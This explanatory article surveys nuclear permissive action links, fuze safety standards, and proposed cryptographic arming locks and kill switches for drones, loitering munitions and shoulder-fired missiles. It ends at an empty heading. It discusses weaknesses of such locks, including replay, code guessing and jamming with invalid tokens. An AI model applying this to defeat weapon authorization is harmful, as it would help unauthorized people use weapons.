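# Coded arming locks for autonomous conventional weapons

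## What a permissive action link is and what it would be attached to

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot arm until someone enters the right code, and unless it has armed, it should not produce a nuclear explosion even if it receives a firing signal. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the 1960s. The details of their design remain secret, but declassified memoranda and official handbooks explain fairly well what they do.

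The idea might also be useful for conventional weapons. Armies now field drones and missiles that can search for a target and attack it well after launch, sometimes with nobody watching. An arming lock is any coded device that keeps a conventional weapon from arming without authorization. It might ensure that such a drone or missile could attack only while a human command to attack was in force. Conventional weapons already contain safety mechanisms, some closely related to those in nuclear warheads, but these serve a different purpose from a lock.

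### The nuclear lock

The official definition of a permissive action link (PAL) appears in *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. A PAL is a device, inside a nuclear weapon system or attached to it, that blocks arming, launching or both until someone enters "a prescribed, discrete code or combination". Cables and equipment outside the weapon can be part of it. The definition sets no condition on the target, the reason for the attack or who enters the code, so the correct code is all a PAL requires.

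American officials class PALs under "use control", their term for the features and procedures that permit authorized use of a nuclear weapon and hinder any other use. Some weapons also have a mechanism that lets a crew disable the warhead without exploding it, or sensors that detect tampering and wreck critical parts. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says that coded devices "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts" from achieving a nuclear detonation, a weaker claim than prevention. The length of the delay depends on how well the weapon's builders have protected the lock against bypass.

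The first PALs were meant mainly to stop allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. During the 1950s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies to offset a larger Soviet army, although American law reserved the decision to use them to the president. Around 1960 an American inspection team found loaded aircraft on German and Turkish runways with local pilots in the cockpits. The only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists four kinds of user whom a PAL guards against: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or coerced American troops, and allies. By Bellovin's account, the army and air force of one ally, either Greece or Turkey, apparently confronted each other over American warheads in 1974.

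Some of the worry was about Americans. Bellovin quotes an officer who served under General Thomas Power, head of the command that ran the American bombers and long-range missiles. The officer had worried that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the force.

President John F. Kennedy gave the order in June 1962, over the resistance of much of the military. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) consists of that order and a longer memorandum from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four things that a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

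1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make sure that a group or a foreign power that seized a weapon by force could not use it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards went some way toward stopping a lone individual. Protection against seizure was not yet possible because it required weapons that would destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which put locks on all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The estimated cost was about $23 million.

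Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready, and as loosely controlled, as before the lock was fitted. The lock makes a code necessary, but which level of command holds that code is a separate decision that can change overnight.

The PAL hardware of 1962 was crude. For bombs that could not easily take an electromechanical switch, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket that received the arming plug. This was an interim measure, but according to Bellovin, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Meanwhile, engineers developed a series of coded switches, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists by letter.

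| Category | Code | Features |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | Mechanical combination | Combination lock |
| A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch |
| B | 4 digits | Crews can operate it from the ground or from an aircraft; later versions limit the number of tries |
| C | 6 digits, one code | Limited tries, then lockout |
| D | 6 digits, several codes | Limited tries, then lockout |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | Limited tries, then lockout |

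The limit on tries matters at least as much as the length of the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, and with no limit, someone testing one every five seconds could try them all in about fourteen hours. If the switch locked after, say, ten wrong entries, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000 of opening a six-digit lock and one in 100 billion of opening a twelve-digit lock. Bellovin notes that on the newer models, too many wrong codes disable the weapon permanently.

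Separate codes can also unlock one group of weapons while leaving the rest locked, or disarm, test or rekey the device. The president carries a different code, on a small card, to authenticate an order. Air bases hold the unlocking codes in encrypted form. An order to use a weapon is therefore separate from the means of unlocking it, although both may travel in the same message.

### Safety and security

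A PAL is a security device, designed to resist an adversary, while a safety device protects against accidents. Unlike a fire or a lightning strike, a thief can study the manual and return with better tools. Defenses that work very well against one kind of threat may do little against the other, and officials write separate requirements for them. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) has one standard that covers inadvertent arming or launch, in normal conditions and in credible accidents, and another that covers unauthorized access and unauthorized acts, by physical or digital means.

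Much of the lock-like hardware inside a nuclear warhead is safety equipment. Designers enclose the parts that can set off the weapon in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. A switch called a strong link controls the path through the barrier. It stays electrically open until it receives the right signal, and it can withstand severe shock, heat and voltage. Because no switch survives everything, designers add a weak link, a component that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early under stress, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fuel fire, the weak link fails first, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong link gives way.

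Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident.

A strong link closes when it receives the unique signal, a fixed pattern of long and short electrical pulses. In the version Bellovin describes, the signal has 24 pulses, each either long or short. That gives about 16.8 million possible patterns, so random noise is unlikely to produce the right one. Accidents can also generate regular signals, such as the steady chatter of a loose contact, so designers choose patterns unlike anything found in nature. A single wrong pulse makes the strong link lock up. A modern firing set has two strong links with different patterns. One requires human intent, so its pattern must not be stored in the weapon and a person has to enter it. The other pattern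 is usually stored in the weapon, in a subsystem that senses the trajectory.

The unique signal resembles a password, but its pattern is unclassified. The signal has to be unlike anything an accident could produce, and publishing it does not make a lightning strike more likely to reproduce it. Secrecy would help only against people, and the PAL guards against them. Bellovin calls the unique signal "a safety system, not a security system". The difference also affects how a crew enters the signal, because analysts concluded that a keyboard, the natural way to type a password, was unsuitable.

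Environmental sensors fall somewhere between the two. They prevent arming until they detect the physical events of a proper delivery in the right order. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* gives the order for a missile warhead as acceleration, deceleration and then heating. The purpose is mainly safety, since a warhead that falls off a truck does not go through this sequence. But a thief with a warhead and no missile would also struggle to reproduce it, so the Department of Defense credits trajectory sensing with both safety and control. The sensors do not provide this control against someone who also has the missile, since launching it can produce the whole sequence.

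### Loitering munitions and autonomous weapons

Among conventional weapons, the question of a lock is most pressing for those that wait before they strike, such as loitering munitions. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines a loitering munition as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over a target, detect it and crash into it. Unlike a large armed drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which fires missiles and returns, it carries its warhead in its own body and destroys itself in the attack. The soldier who launches one may know what kind of target it will hit but not exactly where or when.

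An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many loitering munitions do not fit that description. Manufacturers advertise most current models as having a human "in the loop", an operator who approves each strike over a two-way data link and can call it off if conditions change. The Israeli Harpy is the usual counterexample. Its makers designed it to attack air defenses by homing in on radar emissions, and analysts widely regard it as capable of striking with no human involvement after launch. Bode and Watts acknowledge that it remains unclear whether any army has fielded it in that mode.

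When a weapon does operate that way, the last human act is launching or otherwise activating it. Any authority for the eventual strike dates from that moment, even if the strike comes much later and the commander has since changed their mind.

### How an ordinary fuze arms

Conventional munitions have their own arming mechanism, the fuze, which controls when and how they explode. The fuze includes a safe-and-arm device that physically interrupts the explosive train, the chain of explosives running from a small, sensitive first element to the main charge. While the train is interrupted, the first element can go off by accident without setting off the warhead.

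The American rules for these devices are in a Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-1316. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, the US Army fuze engineer Redington (2024) traces them to experience with earlier fuzes. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to go off by accident. A requirement for two independent "environments" came in with the fuzes of the Second World War. *MIL-STD-1316E* defines environments as specific physical conditions to which the fuze may be exposed.

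In a stored artillery shell, for example, two separate safety features hold the explosive train in its interrupted position. When the gun fires, the violent acceleration releases one feature, and the spin from the rifled barrel releases the other. A delay then keeps the shell safe until it is far enough from the gun crew, when the elements of the train line up and arm it. If a soldier drops the shell on concrete, the jolt might mimic the acceleration of firing, but the second feature will still hold because the shell is not spinning thousands of times a minute.

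Two features reduce the risk mainly because they fail independently, with no common cause, so their failure probabilities multiply. If each fails once in a thousand cases, both fail together once in a million. Redington gives the same figure as the maximum probability of arming before launch. The limit rises to one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the launch tube and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance.

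All of these conditions concern whether a launch has taken place, not who ordered it. A shell undergoes the same acceleration and spin, and arms at the same point in its flight, whether the gunners are obeying a lawful order, have mutinied, or belong to an enemy force that captured the gun. An ordinary fuze therefore has rough counterparts to a nuclear weapon's strong links and environmental sensors, but no counterpart to the PAL.

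Small drones fit this scheme awkwardly because a quadcopter lifts off gently and does not spin like a shell. A Defense Standardization Program (2026) briefing on fuze standards lists MIL-STD-1316 as a guiding standard for unmanned systems, along with JOTP-057, a guideline for fuzes that an operator controls remotely. Army engineers are also adapting the hardware. The U.S. Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* mentions a safe-and-arm device for drone munitions that will comply with MIL-STD-1316. The U.S. Army's *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* describes another fuze that can recognize which warhead a soldier has attached, adjust its safety settings to match, and arm in a set sequence, with guidance through the operator's goggles.

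Remote control brings a person into the arming sequence, which is a step toward a lock. But unless the fuze also checks a code, or something like one, to verify that the sender is authorized, it will arm for anyone who can send the command.

### Number, price and time

Nuclear weapons are few, and their owners watch them closely. The United States has several thousand warheads, and its rules require at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to one. Small drones are becoming numerous and will be less closely watched. According to a July 2025 memorandum from the US Secretary of War, quoted by the Defense Standardization Program, "every squad will have low-cost, expendable drones". A squad of about nine soldiers will use up many drones and lose others.

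A weapon's price limits what a designer can add to it. A lock costs very little compared with a nuclear warhead, but conventional weapons can be much cheaper. Bode and Watts cite an estimate as low as $6,000 for the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition small enough for infantry to carry, though they think about $50,000 is more likely. Adding a $500 lock would raise the higher price by one percent and the lower by more than eight percent.

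Nuclear and autonomous conventional weapons also differ in the time available to decide. A nuclear lock can stay shut for decades and need to open only once, and a whole communications system exists to deliver that one order, though a warning of incoming missiles may leave a president only minutes to decide. Wiesner assumed in 1962 that a code could reach the weapon wherever a "go" order could. Bode and Watts compare the Switchblade 300 with a large reconnaissance drone that flies for over thirty hours, more than 100 times as long, which suggests that the Switchblade stays in the air for under twenty minutes. If approval takes five minutes, it uses up at least a quarter of the flight, and a moving target may have left by then.

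## How a coded arming lock for a drone or missile would work

An ordinary fuze can detect that a weapon has been launched. An arming lock would also require that someone with authority has approved an attack by this weapon at this place and time. The approval would arrive as an authorization token, a short digital message cryptographically protected against forgery and alteration. If the token passed the lock's checks, the lock would close a circuit that the warhead needs in order to arm.

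No army is publicly known to field a drone or missile with a complete lock of this kind, but many of the parts appear in combat aircraft, a patent for ground robots, and a remotely fired munition that the US Army sent to Afghanistan in 2009.

### The authorization token

Suppose an infantry company has twelve loitering munitions, and its commander wants them to attack armored vehicles in a valley for the next forty minutes. An officer fills in a form on a tablet, and the software packs the entries into a message of about 28 bytes, much shorter than a typical text message.

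| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon or group | Group B, twelve munitions | Other weapons arming on the same token |
| Area | Circle of 3 km radius around a map point | Attacks outside the valley |
| Start time | 14:00 | Attacks before friendly troops have left |
| Expiry time | 14:40 | Attacks after the order has gone stale |
| Target class | Armored vehicles | Attacks on other targets, if the targeting software obeys |
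| Counter | 318 | Reuse of an older token |

The officer's tablet then calculates a digital signature from all the fields together. If anyone changes a single digit of the expiry time, the signature no longer matches. A separate signature for each field would be much weaker, because an enemy could combine the area from Monday's token with the expiry time from Tuesday's.

The lock can compare a time with its clock and a position with a stored boundary, but it cannot check the target class, because it has no camera and so cannot tell a tank from a bus. At most it can pass the class to the targeting software, which may misidentify the target.

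The officer chooses the forty minutes by judgment, and the right length depends mostly on how long the weapon may be out of radio contact.

### From token to armed warhead

Inside the weapon, the sequence might run as follows.

1. The weapon receives the token through a cable before launch, or by radio in flight.
2. The lock checks the signature. If it is wrong, the lock discards the token and changes nothing else.
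3. The lock checks that the token names this weapon or its group, and that the counter is higher than on any token it has accepted before. It then saves the new counter value in memory that survives a loss of power.
4. The lock compares its clock with the start and expiry times, and its position with the area. It repeats this comparison several times a second for the rest of the flight.
5. While every condition holds, the lock keeps a switch closed in the circuit that powers the safe-and-arm device. That device still needs its usual physical evidence of launch before it lines up the explosive train.
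6. If the token expires or the weapon leaves the area, the switch opens.

The lock has to check a token's signature before saving its counter. Otherwise an enemy could send a forged token with a counter of four billion. The lock would reject the token but save the counter, and would then reject every genuine token after that as out of date.

The counter is meant to stop replay, in which an enemy records a genuine token and sends it again later. The signature is still valid because the copy is identical to the original. The expiry time blocks a replay the next day, but not one ten minutes later. Suppose the officer issues token 318 at 14:00, then learns that civilians have entered the valley and sends token 319 at 14:10 to cancel the attack. If the enemy, or a careless relay station, sends 318 again at 14:15, a weapon that has accepted 319 will reject it, but a weapon that never received 319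 will still treat 318 as valid until 14:40.

Opening the switch in the last step may come too late, because some safe-and-arm devices cannot return to the safe position once they have armed, even if their power is cut. The designer can choose a device that can return to safe, add another switch to the circuit that fires the detonator, or delay arming until the final approach. A drone that flies at 30 meters per second and arms five seconds before impact is 150 meters from its target when it arms, so there is little time afterward for an approval to lapse.

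*MIL-STD-2088B*, an American military standard for the racks that hold bombs under aircraft, provides a model for a switch that returns to safe. Each rack has a safety interlock, and its drive mechanism must let the interlock return to safe when the intent to release the bomb ends or the rack loses power. An arming lock with the same rule would leave the warhead safe if the battery died or a wire broke.

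### Why the lock needs its own circuit

The cheapest lock would be one line in the targeting software that arms the warhead if the token is valid. A single program would then find the target, decide to attack and check its own permission. A bug elsewhere in the program could make it skip the check, and an intruder who took control of the program could delete the check. Engineers would also have to show that the check still worked after every update, and an army at war may update its targeting software every few weeks as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

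Aircraft designers faced a similar problem when they began sending orders to bombs and missiles as data. MIL-STD-1760 is the American standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and its weapons. Under it, orders to arm or release a weapon travel over a data cable that also carries routine traffic, so a computer fault might produce a false order. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1760 Application Guidelines* (1991), which two contractors wrote, explain how to guard against false orders.

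One safeguard is a separate wire called release consent. The aircraft puts 28 volts on this wire to enable the dangerous functions it commands over the data cable. The guidelines recommend that the voltage appear only after a deliberate act by the crew, such as pulling the trigger. They also recommend at least three switches between the power source and any safety-critical output, so that a self-test can close each switch in turn while the others stay open. The last switch should be mechanical, because its air gap stops stray radio energy from activating the circuit. Another should be a semiconductor, which vibration cannot shake closed.

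The data cable has its own safeguard. Each dangerous order consists of two data words: a control word that contains the order and an authority word that contains a check code calculated from it. The weapon acts only if the two match. The software that writes control words does not contain the formula for authority words. A separate processor supplies the authority words and reads the cockpit switches directly. If the master arm switch is off, this processor does not produce the authority word for arming, even if the first processor requests it.

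As a compromise between one processor and four separate boxes, the contractors kept the two critical functions on separate processors, with separately designed software, and isolated the targeting and inventory software that users often want to change. They rejected running everything on one processor because it would be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to show that no single failure could trigger a dangerous action. Four separate boxes would have added cost and weight.

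The standard allows a valid but accidental pair of words at most once in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would average three such pairs a year. The consent wire reduces the danger because an accidental order could take effect only if the wire carried voltage at the same moment.

These are safety features, like a nuclear weapon's unique signal. The formula for the authority word is not secret, and a thief in the cockpit can flip the same switches as the pilot. The connection also ends when the weapon leaves the aircraft, so the pilot cannot use it to withdraw consent once a missile is in flight. SAE International's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012) lets the fuze itself monitor whether the release was intentional, but this also provides evidence only about the moment of release.

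An arming lock could use this layout with cryptography added. It would have a small processor with its own memory for the keys, the counter and the program. The targeting computer could send a token and read back whether the lock had accepted it, but it would have no electrical path for writing to that memory. The lock would still run software, but the program would be short and would stay the same from one mission to the next, so engineers could examine it far more thoroughly than a targeting system. The designers of the first PALs used a similar arrangement. A 1961 design put the decoder deep inside the nuclear weapon, where its output switch interrupted the arming circuits, and ran a cable from the decoder to an accessible connector for entering the code.

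The separation has to cover the lock's inputs as well. If the lock gets the time and position from the flight computer, faulty or corrupted flight software can supply whatever values open the switch. The lock therefore needs its own clock and probably its own navigation receiver, which adds cost and weight. Even a separate receiver can give the wrong position.

Some experimental evidence comes from ordinary software. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as sending email or issuing refunds. Each approval covers one exact action and expires, and if anything fails, the checkpoint refuses or postpones the action. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old approval for a new action failed. A million copies of one request, sent through 64 parallel processes, never caused the action to happen twice. A typical decision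 took about two milliseconds on an Apple computer, so a check like this would barely delay a drone.

A warhead needs a stronger safeguard than the checkpoint in these tests. Fatmi reports that the checkpoint covered 99.93 percent of attempts in normal operation. By the formula given for that figure, about seven attempts in 10,000 ended in an action without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test. Even so, designers of ordinary fuzes work to a limit of one in a million for arming before launch, about 700 times lower.

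### Shared secret keys and public-key signatures

A lock could also check tokens without signatures, using a secret key shared by the officer's device and the weapon. The device combines the key with the contents of the token to produce a short number called a tag. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the token only if the tags match. With a digital signature, the officer's device holds a secret key and the weapon holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

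Shared keys suit small, cheap weapons because a tag can be as short as four bytes and almost any processor can calculate one quickly. But the weapon contains everything needed to create a token, so anyone who extracts the key from one drone can authorize every other drone that shares it.

Giving each weapon its own key limits that damage to a single drone but makes group orders clumsy. A token for 200 drones would need 200 tags, or 800 bytes, and the officer's device would have to store 200 secrets. A single signature would work for all 200 drones and take up 64 bytes, a common length for modern signatures.

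With signatures, a drone contains no secret that could authorize another drone. The army could print the public key on the casing. It would still have to stop anyone from replacing that key, because a thief who installed their own could sign tokens that the weapon would accept. Someone also has to load the right key into each weapon and update it when officers change, which is a large task for a fleet of many thousands.

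Signatures take longer to send. The 28-byte token with two 64-byte signatures comes to 156 bytes, which takes about half a second to send over a slow military radio at 2,400 bits per second. That is tolerable for a drone, but extremely low frequency radio to a submarine carries only about one bit a minute after error correction, so even a single 64-byte signature would take more than eight hours to arrive, which is too long. By 1998 American engineers had built a prototype PAL that used public-key cryptography, but it had not entered service.

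Quantum computers may eventually be able to forge the 64-byte signatures. The shortest signature in ML-DSA, the main American standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, is 2,420 bytes. Sending two of those over the same slow radio would take about sixteen seconds, a noticeable part of a twenty-minute flight.

A designer could combine the two methods. Before launch, when the weapon is on a cable and time matters less, the officer could load a signed token and a new secret key. Short radio messages with four-byte tags could then renew or cancel the approval. A key later extracted from the wreckage would be useless because it was valid only for that flight.

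### Two approvals

An army may want two officers to approve an attack, as the United States requires two people for access to a nuclear weapon. Each officer signs the same token with their own secret key, and the lock opens only if it finds two valid signatures from different people on its list. If the list names five officers and any two can approve, the drones can still be armed when one officer is absent.

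The older method is to split one code between two people. Some mechanical PALs had four-digit combinations so that two people could know two digits each. The weakness of this method is that a person who knows two digits has only 100 combinations left to try, compared with 10,000 for someone who knows none.

A better split gives each person a number that reveals nothing about the code by itself. If the code is 4719, one officer might receive four random digits, say 8053, and the other would receive 6766. The second number is chosen so that adding the two digit by digit, without carrying, produces the code. The first digits, 8 and 6, add up to 14, which leaves 4. The officer with 8053 still has 10,000 possible codes to consider, because each one matches a different second number. Cryptographers split long digital keys in the same way.

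Even when a key is split well, the officers must combine their parts to use it, and the device on which they do so then holds the whole key. An intruder who compromises that device can sign any number of further tokens. With two signatures, the secret keys are never together on one device, and the token records whose keys approved the attack. The second signature adds 64 bytes to the token, which is probably worthwhile for most drones.

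Either way, the lock can confirm only that someone used both keys, so one officer could still borrow the other's device or approve whatever appears on the screen.

### Guessing a code

An enemy without a key might try to guess the tag. A four-byte tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so ten tries would have about a 2.3 in a billion chance of finding the right one. If the weapon used a six-digit code instead, five tries would have a 5 in a million chance, which is about 2,000 times higher.

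These odds are for a single weapon, but drones may be deployed in very large numbers. If an enemy collected 10,000 drones, each with a different code, and used up the permitted tries on every one, the chance of unlocking at least one would be about five percent with six-digit codes and about one in 43,000 with 32-bit tags. A six-digit code that seems adequate for a few hundred closely guarded warheads is a poor choice for a large fleet of cheap drones.

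As with a PAL, the lock's security depends heavily on limiting the number of tries. Without a limit, a machine testing 1,000 values a second could try every six-digit code in 17 minutes and every 32-bit tag in 50 days.

On a drone, however, the limit on wrong tries can become a weakness. A nuclear crew enters a PAL code at the weapon or from the aircraft carrying it, so a stranger has little opportunity to use up the tries, but a drone that takes tokens by radio may receive them from anyone within range. If ten wrong tokens locked it permanently, an enemy could disable a whole group of drones by broadcasting invalid ones.

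The lock could limit the rate of tries instead of the total. If it allowed one wrong token a second, a guesser would get 1,200 tries during a twenty-minute flight and have about a one in 3.6 million chance of matching a 32-bit tag. A flood of false tokens might still keep the lock from checking a genuine one. A lock that used full-length signatures would need no limit, because no realistic number of guesses would produce a valid signature.

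The secret key has to be much longer than the tag, because an enemy who records one genuine token and its tag can test possible keys on a separate computer, where the lock cannot count the attempts. Trying every 32-bit key would take minutes at most, while trying every 128-bit key would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a trillion guesses a second.

### Remote firing in the field

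The US Army already has a munition, the XM7 Spider, that waits for a target and fires only on a human command. Soldiers place it on the ground by hand. It is an alternative to older antipersonnel mines and satisfies a 2004 policy requiring the military to give up mines that stay dangerous indefinitely. According to *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, a Pentagon test report for the 2009 fiscal year, one Spider field has up to 63 control units with six miniature grenade launchers each, so a single operator's station can control as many as 378 launchers.

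Each unit can throw out tripwires. If someone touches a tripwire, the unit sends an encrypted signal and the operator decides whether to fire, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*. The operator works from a rugged laptop up to about 1.5 kilometers away, or about 4 kilometers with a relay.

Spider could originally attack without waiting for the operator. The Army removed that capability, so Spider could engage a target only on the operator's command. The testers concluded that this change and the equipment's complexity together reduced a unit's ability to control and fight with a Spider field. The Army still sent 66 partial systems to three brigades between February and May 2009.

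Spider is the fielded system most like an arming lock, but its operator sends each firing command in real time. Each approval is used immediately, so it needs no expiry time, and the munition cannot fire if the radio link fails. A drone lock would have to store an approval and keep checking whether it still applied.

Tests of an upgraded Spider control unit also showed that such equipment is hard to build well. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported that soldiers in a May 2016 trial completed their missions, but the system's computer got through only 13 of 20 (65 percent) without an essential failure. The requirement was 96 percent for a 72-hour mission. Before the trial, the Army had not corrected all four cybersecurity vulnerabilities found in an assessment that January. DOT&E judged that the components would not survive in an operational environment because of their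 cybersecurity problems.

Another precedent is the "remote digital firing system" that the American company iRobot patented in the 2000s for robots that carry explosive charges, such as bomb-disposal robots. The operator inserts a small memory plug into the robot's firing circuit, which generates random codes, stores them and copies them to the plug. The operator then moves the plug to the control panel. Each firing message from the panel must contain one of these codes, which the circuit checks against its own copy before firing.

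The plug avoids the problem of delivering keys because a person carries the secret by hand from one device to the other. The codes work for only one session, so a recording from an earlier mission is useless. The operator has to stand next to the robot beforehand, which is also possible with a drone about to take off. The method does not limit where the robot may fire.

Only the signed token and the circuit that would enforce its time and area limits on a weapon already in flight have no publicly known counterpart in the field. Both are still proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related legal scheme that would register each AI system, including autonomous weapons, under the name of a responsible person and check its actions as they happen against legal terms cryptographically attached to it. For military use, the terms would come from the mission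 plan. A weapon would still need its own circuit to keep the warhead safe when the check failed.

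## The case for building locks into weapons

Advocates of locks on conventional weapons usually begin with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engines. In the 1980s the United States gave Stingers to Afghan fighters for use against Soviet aircraft. After the Soviet army left in 1989, the United States tried to buy the missiles back, offering $100,000 or more for each. It had delivered several hundred and recovered only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015). *Could New Technology Cut Risk of Giving Syrian Rebels Anti-Aircraft Missiles?* (Chalian 2012) cites reports of a much larger delivery, about 2,300. A single missile can threaten an airliner, but neither delivery figure shows how many usable ones remained, because the fighters had fired some of them.

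Some officials had worried about this before the deliveries began. In 1985 Michael Pillsbury, then at the Defense Department, visited a Stinger factory in Virginia and asked whether the batteries could be made to go dead after two or three years. The engineers thought they could do almost anything given enough time, but nothing within thirty days. Some of the missiles sent to Afghanistan reportedly did have batteries that would expire.

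Advocates mainly argue that when a weapon goes missing, a lock shifts the burden of acting from the supplier to the holder. The supplier of an unlocked missile has to find it and buy it back, possibly decades later. If the missile needs a fresh code every few months, the holder has to come back to the supplier for each code, which a thief cannot do.

### Arming allies who may lose the weapons

The military analyst Anthony Cordesman (2012), in *A Technological Fix for Safely Arming Syria's Rebels*, applied this argument to the Syrian civil war. Cordesman called light guided missiles "equalizers" because they let lightly armed rebels hold off a government with aircraft and tanks. The United States was refusing to supply them, partly for fear that extremists would get hold of them. Cordesman proposed several controls, all small enough to fit inside a shoulder-fired missile:

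- a satellite-navigation chip that disables the missile outside a permitted area
- a clock that disables it on a set date unless someone enters a code to extend its life
- activation codes, issued only to moderate groups, that need regular replacement
- a device that blocks firing near American or allied forces or civil aircraft
- an enabling code that works only when an American or allied adviser is present

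The last of these comes closest to requiring a current human command, because a person on the spot has to agree. The others restrict the place, the period or the target, but leave the rebels to decide when to fire.

Former officials of both parties supported the idea. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who had served in the State Department under President Obama, told Chalian that a location limit would make it much more certain that a missile supplied to the rebels would not bring down an American airliner elsewhere. Elliott Abrams, who had served under President George W. Bush, would also support supplying missiles if the United States could prevent their later abuse. Robert Drolet, a retired general who had managed the Army's Stinger program, assumed that location control was technically possible but still opposed the plan. He expected development and testing to take longer than the war, and thought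 the consequences of a failed lock were too serious to risk.

In 2014, the militant group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It used some of this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. The United States then began air strikes against equipment it had supplied and sent new weapons to the Kurds. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, an essay for Scientific American, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2014) argued that existing technology might have let the owners disable the captured equipment remotely.

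Under Zittrain's design, a tank or missile would stop working on a set date unless it received a digitally signed renewal from a satellite. Renewals would go out automatically, so the owner would have to act only after a theft, by withholding the next one. In Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* (2014), Zittrain suggested a renewal every six months or so and compared the scheme to land mines that expire. In an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain added that the technology for directing drones securely might also work for kill switches.

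Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The army that bought the weapons could hold it, which would have let Iraq disable the tanks it lost. The supplier could hold it, which would turn weapons into "a service rather than a product" and send many buyers elsewhere. The United Nations Security Council could hold it and use it after a vote, though a permanent member would usually veto its use.

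Both proposals mainly address theft. Requiring renewal every six months can stop a militia from using a tank it captured last year, but it can't stop a drone whose commander changed their mind ten minutes ago. The token for loitering munitions described earlier would expire after forty minutes. Both locks could use the same cryptography, but an autonomous weapon has to receive and check its permissions during a battle, while a tank could receive its renewal in a depot.

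### What governments agreed and what engineers would have to build

Governments had endorsed the idea of locks on shoulder-fired missiles before either proposal appeared. In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate arms export controls, agreed to add "technical performance and/or launch control features" to new designs. The commitment applies only as the technology becomes available to each state, and the features should not make the missile less effective for its legal user. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted the same wording. The Group of Eight, a forum of large economies, promised only to examine whether such features were feasible.

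These conditions required little of governments. Small Arms Survey found that most producing countries, including the United States, had introduced no new model between 2003 and 2015. An old design with new electronics does not clearly count as newly designed, so a state could keep producing unlocked missiles for years without breaking its promise.

The brief examines how engineers might add a lock to a missile like the Stinger, and it describes three kinds of control.

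| Control | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limited power supply | The battery fails after a set period, perhaps one to five years | Fighters have run older missiles on improvised batteries |
| Location lock | A satellite-navigation receiver blocks launch outside a permitted area | The receiver may need 15 minutes to find its position after long storage, but a Stinger battery lasts 45 seconds |
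| Key or code | The user supplies a physical key, a typed code or a signal from a separate device | A thief may take the key along with the missile |

Time is a problem for all three. A Stinger operator trains to activate the missile, track an aircraft and fire within ten seconds, so there is no time to request permission once an enemy aircraft appears. The crew would need authorization beforehand, and it would have to last as long as they might wait for a target.

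One promising place for such a control is a box that the missile's operator already wears on a belt. It sends a radio query to an approaching aircraft and listens for the coded reply of a friendly one. Crews take the box back to headquarters every few days to recharge it and load new secret codes, and the same visit could renew permission to fire. The missile would need significant changes, however, because it now fires whether or not the box is attached.

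Small Arms Survey also recommends that the authorization contain something the missile needs in order to work, such as data for steering or for the fuze. An intruder who bypassed the authorization check would then still lack part of the missile's operating data. An arming lock built around a single switch does not have this protection, because bypassing the switch is enough to defeat it, although designers could combine the two methods.

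Adding a lock to each new missile could well be cheaper than protecting aircraft. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated that fitting anti-missile systems to more than 3,600 American airliners and running them for twenty years would cost $43 billion, or about $12 million per aircraft. Small Arms Survey thought that modifying the weapon might be the more viable strategy.

Its verdict was favorable but cautious. Locks could significantly reduce the danger from lost and stolen missiles, although the system for issuing and renewing codes might take more effort than the locks. They would do nothing about the thousands of unlocked missiles already in circulation. The greatest difficulty would be to ensure that "authorized firings do not fail, and that unauthorized firings do not succeed". These aims conflict whenever the lock cannot verify authorization, for example because its clock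 has stopped. Opening the lock in such cases may let a thief fire the missile, while keeping it shut may leave a soldier unable to fire at an attacking aircraft.

### The Polish missiles

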